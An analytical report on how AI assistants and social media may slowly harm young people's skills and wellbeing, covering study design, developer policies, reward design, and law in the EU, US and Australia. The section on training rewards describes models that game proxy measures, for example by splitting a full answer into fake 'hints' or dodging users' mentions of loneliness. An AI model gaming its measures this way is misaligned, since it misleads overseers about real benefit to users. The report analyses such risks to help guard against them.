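A benchmark estimates how an assistant behaves with invented users. It doesn't measure how that behaviour affects real people, and the effect could be zero for one person and large for another. A pupil whose assistant refuses to write her essay may write it herself or paste the question into another chatbot, and the assistant gets the same score either way. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know the long-term consequences of the behaviours they found, and Sturgeon and colleagues tell developers not to treat their scores as targets.

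Benchmarks would be much more useful if trials connected them to outcomes. Doctors treat high blood pressure because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes, so they needn't wait for a stroke to know whether a drug is working. Researchers could similarly assign people to assistants that score high or low on encouraging learning, and see whether the scores predict unaided test results a year later. The Turkish trial gives some reason for hope, because its hint-giving tutor prevented the loss in the exam and would presumably have scored higher than the plain chatbot.

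### Obstacles to long studies

Assistants can change greatly during a study. Sturgeon and colleagues scored Claude 3.5 Haiku at 93.5% on keeping social boundaries and the later Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.7%. Wang and Baiocchi's definitions assume that the tool stays the same throughout. Researchers could instead assign a rule for the assistant to follow, such as giving a hint before an answer, and apply it to each new model as it comes out. The trial would then measure the effect of the rule, and developers could still use the rule after the models in the study were obsolete.

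Amy Orben, who runs the Bradford trial, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in *Science* that research on technology is now too slow to hold companies to account. According to the University of Cambridge, they propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold of proof at which researchers could start testing remedies while still studying the harm. The threshold would drop further for a company that obstructed research. They also want public registries where people can report harms.

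Registries of reported harms should work well for sudden harms, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. They suit slow harms less well, because a person has to notice the harm and connect it with the assistant before reporting it. A pupil who never learned to build an argument may do neither. Reports also don't show how many users were unharmed.

#### Too few non-users

Comparisons with people who never use AI are getting harder. Most American children have used a chatbot by 13, and those who haven't may have stricter parents or less interest in technology. Assigning people to different versions of an assistant avoids the need for non-users, but it can't detect harm that all the versions share. To detect that harm, researchers would need a group that takes a long break from AI, or younger children whose families agree to let them start using it at different times.

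Participants can also use other assistants during the trial. If pupils in the hint group do 40% of their AI work with an ordinary chatbot, an effect of 0.24 shrinks to about 0.14, and the trial needs roughly 770 people per group instead of 280. Screen recordings would reveal this outside use, but they would involve much more surveillance.

#### Data, privacy and consent

AI companies hold most of the long conversation histories. Outside researchers can use published or donated transcripts, but donors may leave out conversations that embarrass them. Companies could run much better studies by giving a new version of an assistant to a random share of users and following them for months. Wang and Baiocchi cite work from 2015 that already used such methods to measure how users' responses to online adverts changed with repeated exposure. A company could likewise measure how users' requests for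 whole answers change as they keep using an assistant. It would still need to test what users can do without the assistant, which its logs don't show, and outsiders would need a way to check the results.

Removing names from a conversation may not hide who wrote it, and users also disclose things about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random errors before any data leave a user's device. In a simple version, a phone checks whether its owner let the assistant make an important decision that week, then tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends a random yes or no. If the true share is 10%, about 30% of phones will send a yes. Researchers can estimate the true share from that 30% without knowing whether any particular yes is true, but they need about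 nine times as many users to get the same precision as they would from true answers alone.

Consent is hardest with children. Singh and colleagues left minors out of their simulations, partly because they would have needed a different standard for judging a chatbot's behaviour towards a child. A study that followed real children from 12 to 18 would need a parent's permission at the start for conversations the child will have at 15 and might not want anyone to see. Mitchell and colleagues favour dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they share as the study goes on. A 15-year-old could then withhold her late-night chats while still taking the tests. Researchers should allow this, but those chats may be the ones that would show any emotional dependence.

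## What developers can change in a model's behaviour

Developers can change how an assistant behaves without waiting for year-long trials. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should act, and both cover dependence. The companies can also change the product around the model or what training rewards.

### What the companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. Its test for acceptable reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may only want the code, so Claude can write it without adding a lesson. That changes if the person has said they want to become a better programmer, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. Claude may also comfort someone who relies on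 it for emotional support, while showing that it cares whether they have other support.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Users can override many defaults, but nobody can override a "root" rule. One root rule, on real-world ties, forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The model also may not flirt or escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. If a user writes that she feels a little lonely tonight, it can offer to talk, but it shouldn't tell her it wishes it could hold her. If she asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, it should help her think about what has changed and leave the decision to her.

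Under Anthropic's test, two people can make the same request and deserve different answers, because they would want different things after thinking about it. OpenAI's rule depends on what happens to the user's relationships, and the user can't waive it. It covers companionship and big decisions but doesn't mention skills. For schoolwork, the model's behaviour depends heavily on who set up the assistant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give only hints, and a ninth-grader tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because developers' instructions outrank users'. Without such an instruction, it may politely push back on a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

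Both approaches require the model to make a hard judgment. Claude has to guess what someone would endorse, often from a few lines of text. ChatGPT has to recognise when a relationship is weakening a user's wish for human company, though the signs would mostly appear in parts of the user's life that it has no access to. OpenAI accepts in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely has full information about the user's situation.

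Slow harm also makes it harder to judge reliance on an assistant by whether the user would endorse it on reflection. A 16-year-old whose assistant has written her essays for two years may sincerely say that she doesn't care about writing. She might have felt the same anyway, or she might have stopped caring because she never got good at it. Her view before she started relying on the assistant would be better evidence, but Claude would have to know what it was.

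#### Rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company commits to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encouraging offline relationships. The model should neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. Under the rules in place by August 2026, ChatGPT should also not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

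A tester can check for most of these things in a transcript, which makes them easier to enforce than a rule about the user's desire for human company. The ban on implying feelings also fits the view of the specialists who thought it risky for an AI to claim to have shared a teenager's experience.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that its models will always behave as described. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI explains that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

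Developers can substantially change how a model replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. These figures don't measure the effect on users. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, and that ChatGPT is now trained to discourage users from forming an exclusive bond with it.

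### Study modes, reminders and age checks

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, combines most of the product features that might reduce slow harm. Its Study Mode asks guiding questions, works through problems step by step and checks what the pupil has understood. If she seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a "responsible homework reminder" steers her towards Study Mode. She or her parents can set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.

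OpenAI cites research on recall and self-explanation in support of this design, and reports "promising gains in student performance" from its own early evaluation. The announcement gives no figures, and readers can't tell from it whether students took the test without help. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial provides independent support for this approach, but its instructions ruled out full solutions, whereas Study Hours change only the default. OpenAI could test Study Hours by switching them on for a random half of the families who volunteer, then giving all the pupils the same unaided test a term later.

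Break reminders, which OpenAI shows during long sessions, probably target the wrong sign of dependence. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often, but not for longer at a time. A reminder after an hour would miss someone who asks for help with every text message and closes the app within two minutes.

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. The British social media pilots suggest that families can keep to a night-time limit. Parents may also receive a notification in certain high-risk situations, and in August OpenAI added alerts related to eating disorders. Such alerts suit sudden crises better than slow harms, such as a pupil gradually failing to learn algebra, because slow harms have no single moment that would trigger an alert.

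None of this applies to a teenager who gives a false age, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages. When it isn't confident of someone's age, it gives them the teen version and lets adults prove how old they are. This catches more children but also inconveniences more adults. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 adults. A third of the people in the teen version are adults. If a more cautious system identifies 98 of the children but flags 135 adults, adults make up 58%. These mistakes matter more to adults when the teen version is more restrictive.

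In *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Axios expects the launch to revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. Comparing Study Mode with ordinary ChatGPT wouldn't settle that debate.

### Changing what training rewards

A written rule can't cover every situation, and what a model does in the remaining cases depends on its training. Mitchell and colleagues propose using measurements of how people change over time as part of the reward. In its simplest form, this would be

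reward = rating now + w × outcome later

Suppose pupils rate a full solution 0.9 and a hint 0.6. Months later, those who got solutions score 0.3 on an unaided test, and those who got hints score 0.7. If the training reward is the immediate rating plus w times the later test score, the hint gets the higher reward only when w is above 0.75. When training uses only immediate ratings, w is zero and the solution gets the higher reward. Developers therefore have to decide how much later test results matter compared with pupils' immediate satisfaction.

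Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using such measurements as constraints. The company could then train its model for the highest possible ratings without letting people's unaided exam scores fall below a set level. It wouldn't have to weigh ratings against exam scores, but it would still have to choose the level.

Another proposal is to collect people's preferences over much longer periods. A developer could go back to a pupil in June, show her a solution she received in March and a hint she might have been given instead, and ask which she would now prefer. This should correct some hasty ratings. But people's goals change over months, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that most training methods for language models treat goals as fixed. If an assistant has convinced the pupil that maths doesn't matter, she may be happy in June with the solutions she got in March. Training on her answer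 would then reward the assistant for changing her mind.

Developers could also respond to a worsening trend while someone is still using the assistant. When a measure crosses a threshold, the software would change the model's instructions or switch on a safeguard. For example, if a pupil asked for more and more full solutions over several weeks, the assistant could begin offering a hint first.

Such a system would often be wrong. If it checked every user once a week and had a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag about 41% of users with no problem at least once a year. A false alarm does little harm if the system only asks the user a question, but it does a lot if the system locks an adult out of full answers or alerts a parent.

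#### Delayed reward and unclear cause

Developers could use exam results to choose between general policies, such as whether to give a hint first, but hardly to grade individual replies, because the results arrive too late and depend too little on any single reply. Suppose a pupil gets 400 replies between September and her exam in June, and that getting hints instead of solutions would raise her score by 0.2 standard deviations. If every reply contributes equally, one hint adds 0.0005 standard deviations. By the usual rule of 16/d² people per group, where d is the effect in standard deviations, researchers would need 64 million pupils in each group to detect the effect of one hint, but only 400 to detect the combined effect of all the hints.

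Many reinforcement learning methods also give less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 1% per reply, a reward 400 replies away counts for less than 2% of its full value. By then, the company may have replaced the model. Developers can avoid the wait by training a second model to predict the exam result from early signs, such as whether the pupil tries the next problem herself.

The predictions could easily be wrong about cause, because pupils who ask for full solutions may already have been struggling. An assistant could also get a higher reward if its unhelpfulness made struggling pupils leave, because the average would then cover only the stronger pupils who stayed. To avoid both problems, developers would have to assign policies at random and keep track of people who quit.

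Training can also teach a model to score well on a measure without helping anyone. If it earns reward when pupils ask for fewer solutions, it might spread a whole solution over three "hints". If it earns reward when a program finds less loneliness in users' messages, it might change the subject whenever they mention feeling alone, which would improve the score but leave them as lonely as before. A test that pupils take without the assistant is harder to game, although the assistant could still drill them on that one kind of test. Developers need at least one measure that they never train on, to check whether improvements in the others are real.

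### A student who asks for twelve full solutions

Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant for the full solution to a quadratic equation twelve times in October. She pastes in her own attempt the first four times, but only the question after that. How the assistant should respond to the twelfth request depends on the information it has.

| Assistant | What it knows | Reasonable reply | Likely mistake |
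|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the current request | One equation with no attempt | The full solution, clearly explained | Treating the twelfth request like the first |
| Remembers the pattern | Twelve requests, and no attempts since the fourth | A mention of the pattern and an offer to start with a hint | Misjudging a pupil who works on paper and only checks her answers |
| Asked her goal in September | She wants to pass the June exam | A reminder of her goal and a hint | Holding her to a goal she has given up |

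Suppose a student asks an assistant to solve twelve equations, one at a time, and the assistant has access only to the current request. Each worked solution could be justified, because a beginner may learn more from one than from being stuck. But the assistant has no way to detect that she stopped being a beginner around the sixth equation. If it gave everyone hints instead, a father who only wanted to check his son's homework would have to work through a lesson.

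Memory helps, but it doesn't reveal why she stopped showing her work. Say 30% of pupils like her are copying, and that 60% of those who copy would produce this pattern, compared with 10% of those who don't. The chance that she is copying is then

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

The assistant would be wrong about more than one pupil in four, which is a good enough reason to ask the pupil but a poor reason to refuse.

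An assistant that asks about a user's goals at the start doesn't have to guess them. OpenAI wants its models to consider users' long-term goals but not to pursue goals that users haven't stated or clearly implied. Anthropic's test also changes once a user has expressed a wish to improve. A pupil who says she wants to pass an exam in June gives both companies' models a reason to offer her hints in October instead of answers.

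OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions, and a pupil with homework due in an hour will give whatever answer gets her the solution fastest. It is better to ask about her goal at the start of term, when she has less reason to do that. Some people in the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song similarly set their own daily limits in advance. The pupil should still be able to get a full solution on a bad night by asking for one, and to change her goal if she drops maths.

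Remembering a goal also takes memory, but only a sentence. That sentence and a count of how often she tries a problem first would probably be enough for algebra.

### Objections to stepping in

A woman who asks for a finished cover letter has decided how to spend her time, and she may resent an assistant that suggests she write the first draft. OpenAI makes as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to avoid this kind of paternalism. The assistant needs a reason to suggest practice when she asked only for a letter, even though giving the full answer is arguably also a default that the company chose.

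The objection holds for most adults and most tasks. The assistant should write the letter, and mention practice only if the user has said she wants to improve or if other people depend on her skill, as patients depend on a doctor's. The objection is much weaker for a 14-year-old, because her school set the essay so that she would practise and she has less idea of what she will need later.

An assistant should tell users when it is holding back help. If it silently gave worse answers to make people practise, it would be deceiving them, even for a good cause. Under OpenAI's rules, the model generally shouldn't apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user. If an assistant limits its help because of a trend in a user's behaviour, it should explain the limit and let adults switch it off.

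To notice a pattern over several months, a company has to keep a record of what the user does. A teenager's record could include her homework, her quarrels and what she asks late at night. If she thinks her parents might see it, she may stop asking for help when she most needs it. The best way to reduce this risk is to store less. For algebra, a count of her attempts and requests for help would be enough, and it could stay on her phone, where she could look at it or delete it. This works much less well for emotional dependence, because a system would have to know much more about her to detect it.

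Users can also leave for an assistant that does what they ask. OpenAI relies on this when it gives other companies wide freedom to restrict their own products, because it expects overly restrictive ones to be less competitive. Some of the benefit remains even if some users leave. If hints raise unaided scores by 0.2 standard deviations and 30% of pupils switch to a chatbot that gives full solutions, the average gain is still 0.14, as long as the new chatbot is no worse for them than the old one was before it gave hints. The gain would be smaller if the pupils who left were the ones who would have benefited most, which seems likely. Schools can make switching less tempting by regularly testing pupils without AI, and a legal duty on all companies would leave fewer alternatives.

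Developers have a financial reason to do less about these harms than they could. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In one example from its Model Spec, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should tell her that the free plan may be enough. Subscriptions give a company less reason to prolong conversations than advertising does, because a longer chat costs money to run and brings in no extra revenue.

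A subscriber who can no longer write without the assistant is unlikely to cancel. The company would profit from her dependence even if nobody intended it, and her use might look beneficial because she gets good essays. OpenAI's Model Spec covers only the model, while other teams decide on features such as memory and reminders. OpenAI has promised to measure and publish what it learns about teenagers' use. The most convincing result would be evidence that it had kept a change that lowered use and raised unaided test scores.

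## How law treats harm that builds up over years

Courts and regulators can push companies to act when financial interests don't. But injury law developed mostly around events that happen on a specific date, such as a car crash, and is hard to apply to slow harm.

### Problems with proving a slow harm

Civil courts in Britain and the US generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her harm. Suppose a girl used social media for over two hours a day at 14 and has high depressive symptoms at 15. In the Melbourne cohort, heavy users' risk was 1.29 times that of light users. Even if social media caused the whole difference, it would account for only a minority of cases among heavy users:

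share caused = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.29 / 1.29 ≈ 22%

Of every 28 heavy users with high symptoms, about 22 would have had them anyway, and the statistics can't show whether she is one of them. The share of cases caused by heavy use is more than half only if the relative risk is above 2. Evidence from her own life could strengthen her case, for example if her mood fell each time she went back to the app. The formula also leaves out people whose symptoms social media made worse but didn't cause.

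Time limits are another obstacle. The law often gives people only a few years to sue, counted from the injury or from when they could reasonably have discovered it, though in many places childhood doesn't count toward the limit. A pupil whose assistant wrote her essays from age 13 to 16 can't say exactly when she was injured. She may discover the harm at university, or she may blame her poor marks on a lack of talent and never discover it.

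The law may not treat failure to learn a skill as an injury. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man sued because he had finished high school reading at about the level of an 11-year-old. A California appeal court rejected the claim, partly because many things outside a school's control affect whether a child learns. American courts have mostly followed the ruling. It would therefore be hard to hold a chatbot company liable because a user never learned to write.

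### Social media on trial

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm that developed over years. The plaintiff, a young woman, says she became addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Her case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide many similar ones. The jury awarded $6 million over designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

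Plaintiffs have good reason to sue over a platform's design, because US federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A design also affects a user every day, so a plaintiff doesn't have to trace her illness to one video or one evening. California's usual test of causation helps plaintiffs too, because jurors consider whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which it can be even if family trouble or bullying also contributed.

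In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, MediaPost, 2026), and the companies appealed in July. The verdict is about one woman, so it doesn't show that social media harms the average teenager, and another jury could decide differently about someone else.

A state can avoid much of the difficulty by suing over deception. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, New Mexico won $375 million from Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. Such a case depends on whether what the company told people was true, so the state doesn't have to prove what made any particular child depressed.

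Lawsuits against chatbot companies are starting to use both approaches. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, describes a complaint by Kentucky that accuses Character.AI of hooking minors with deceptive, addictive design. Florida has sued OpenAI for allegedly leading consumers to think ChatGPT has clinical expertise. Plaintiffs in such cases could have better evidence than those suing over social media, because chat logs record what the product wrote to the user over months. But such lawsuits suit emotional dependence much better than lost practice, because doctors can diagnose depression but have no diagnosis for someone who writes worse essays than they otherwise would have.

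### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act lets regulators step in before anyone has been hurt. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the underlying goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues tried to measure in Claude conversations.

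The Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, expressly covers "harms that may be accumulated over time", and the company need not have intended significant harm. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create a ban, so a regulator would still have to prove every element of Article 5. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a system is banned only if it meets all the conditions.

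Take two products that a 14-year-old might use under the second ban:

| What a regulator must prove | Assistant that writes her essays | Companion that makes her feel guilty for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| She is vulnerable because of her age | Probably true | Probably true |
| The system exploits this | Doubtful, because it does what she asks | More likely, because it works on her feelings |
| It materially distorts her behaviour | She practises less, but by her own choice | She stays when she meant to go |
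| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Would need evidence of lost learning | Would need evidence of dependence or similar harm |

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the Commission's guidance as requiring distortion that goes beyond "lawful persuasion", which leaves room for an assistant that is simply pleasant and useful. The first ban fits lost skills even less well, because the technique must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. A pupil who gradually stops practising may never make such a decision.

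The words "reasonably likely" help most with slow harm, because a regulator could rely on a randomised trial of the product without first finding a teenager who had already been harmed. But a court would have to decide whether an average loss like the 0.19 standard deviations in the Turkish maths trial is "significant". The bans have applied only since February 2025. In a 2026 report on whether the list of banned practices needs changing, the European Commission noted that the short time since the Act took effect limited its assessment.

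### US chatbot laws

US states have mostly written specific duties for chatbot companies. JCOTS counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 became law. Most proposals require chatbots to disclose regularly that they aren't human, refer users in crisis to help, and not pose as licensed medical professionals. They also give children stricter protection. At least seven states modelled proposals on California's SB 243, passed in 2025.

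SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across many interactions, but the main duties it imposes mostly concern what happens within a single interaction.

| Duty in SB 243 | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm | A crisis in one conversation |
| Keep sexually explicit material from known minors | Harm from one conversation |
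| Tell minors that the chatbot is not human | Partly slow harm, if it limits attachment |
| Remind minors every three hours to take a break | Slow harm, but only in long sessions |

Telling users that they are talking to an AI probably does little to prevent attachment. Participants in the trial of warm and cold chatbots knew this and still became sadder about the conversations ending. The break reminder, like OpenAI's, does not cover frequent short visits. None of the four duties deals with skills or handing over decisions.

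The law also allows people to sue if a violation injures them, which raises the problem of proof again. It exempts smart speakers and some chatbots in video games. Lawmakers added these exemptions at the industry's request, and many advocacy groups withdrew their support as a result. JCOTS reports concern that the exemptions could also cover mainstream chatbots. The law would then miss most of the use that matters, since 78% of teenagers who used AI companions in a British survey named ChatGPT as their preferred one.

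#### A duty to notice dependence

A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required companies with at least 500,000 monthly users to identify when a user is becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. The state could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, so a company that ignored the duty for 30 days could have owed $1.5 million. This approach suits slow harm because the state would have to prove only that the company had no proper system, not that a particular user was harmed. But a company can't detect dependence without watching what people do or write, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. The legislature sent the bill to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study instead of passing it.

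The same bill gave companies 15 days to report deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies linked to a chatbot. A company can meet such a deadline only if it knows when the harm happened, so this kind of reporting doesn't work for harms that develop gradually.

JCOTS recommends trying again with rules for all chatbots, however they are marketed. Two of its suggestions would address slow harms better than SB 243 does. One is to show users a summary of their use, which could reveal frequent short visits that don't trigger break reminders. The other is to consider exempting chatbots whose design limits the risk, such as those that can't remember a user between conversations. That exemption would give companies a reason to leave out memory, but an assistant without memory couldn't detect that a pupil had asked for twelve full solutions in a month.

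Congress had passed no chatbot law when JCOTS reported in August 2026. One proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which would provide some of the missing evidence. It would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters, so they couldn't try stricter rules while the study was running.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. It acted without waiting for proof that social media harms the average child. The maximum fine for companies was at first A$49.5 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). By October 2026 the government had raised it to A$109.2 million, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台*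 (2026). Children and parents face no penalty. Children can still watch whatever is available without an account, and the restrictions don't cover assistants such as ChatGPT.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using a restricted platform fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of those who kept an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

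There was no comparison group, and children tend to use social media more as they get older, so the law's effect could be somewhat larger than these falls. The share of children who thought most others their age used social media also fell, from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that children without it were missing out. These changes could make staying off an app less lonely for a child. But the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

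*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be almost alike except that the law restricts only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law was reducing use below that age. There was no clear jump among the 408 participants, and more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms.

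That result is weaker evidence that the law failed than it sounds. The researchers planned a sample large enough to reliably detect a jump of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a jump of 10. Away from the cut-off, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Subtracting one change from the other, as economists did when they studied Facebook's arrival at US colleges, gives a difference of 18 points. But the groups were small and differed in age, so the law may not have caused this difference.

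Neither study can yet show whether a minimum age protects children, because most children affected by the law are still on the platforms. This is consistent with a survey of 365 adolescents taken just before the law took effect, reported in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Of those who used social media, 75% intended to continue, about half of them by getting round the rules to keep an account.

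*Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia is preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube to enforce the law. In November 2026, the High Court heard challenges to the law from a rights group, which says it violates young people's freedom of political communication, and from Reddit, which also objects on privacy grounds (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Both research teams planned further surveys for the end of the year, and the regulator will continue until late 2027.

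### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The best argument for acting early is that long-term studies take years, and children may be harmed in the meantime. A study that starts with 12-year-olds now won't have results on their whole adolescence until 2032, when they are 18. If it finds harm, neither they nor the children who turned 12 during the study can get those years back. Waiting also rewards companies that keep their data private. JCOTS draws this lesson from social media, where voluntary promises mostly failed and the lack of public data delayed action. It adds that governments have regulated other unsafe products because of documented harm to individuals, without first measuring the effect on the whole population.

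The best argument for waiting is that nobody knows whether legislating or waiting is safer. In the trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled, AI raised unaided test scores on average, so a law that kept pupils away from assistants could leave them knowing less. It could also take an assistant away from a gay teenager who has nobody else to talk to. A badly aimed rule may also do harm by persuading parents and lawmakers that they have dealt with the problem. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, calls for such laws to be based on evidence.

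How much evidence a measure needs depends on what it would cost if the fear turned out to be wrong. If p is the probability that a product is harmful, a rule is worth having on average when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × benefit lost

Suppose a ban would prevent 10 units of harm if assistants are harmful and remove 10 units of benefit if they aren't. The ban is worthwhile only if p, the probability that assistants are harmful, is above 50%. A rule that makes hints the default for schoolwork might prevent 5 units of harm and remove only 1 unit of benefit, because anyone can switch it off. That rule is worthwhile if p is above about 17%. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone could reasonably support the default and oppose the ban on the same evidence.

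Whether a minimum age is worthwhile also depends on how well it is enforced. If it removes only a fifth of children's accounts, as Australia's did in its first months, it can prevent only a small part of the harm. Some of its drawbacks are no smaller, because effective age checks affect adults too.

This favours starting with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as giving researchers access to data, testing pupils regularly without AI and having assistants give hints by default. Banning assistants for children would need much stronger evidence of lost skills than now exists. There is a better case for restricting companions that discourage children from leaving, since children would lose little if those companions turned out to be harmless.

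Early laws can also produce evidence if lawmakers plan for it. Australia surveyed more than 4,000 children before its restrictions began, but the restrictions started everywhere on the same day, leaving no comparison group within the country, as Britain's planned ban would. American states are adopting different chatbot rules at different times, so researchers could compare them much as they compared colleges with and without Facebook, but they would need measurements of children's skills and friendships from before each law took effect. JCOTS suggests reviewing a new law after a year using companies' risk assessments, incident reports and complaints, but these sources would mostly miss lost skills.
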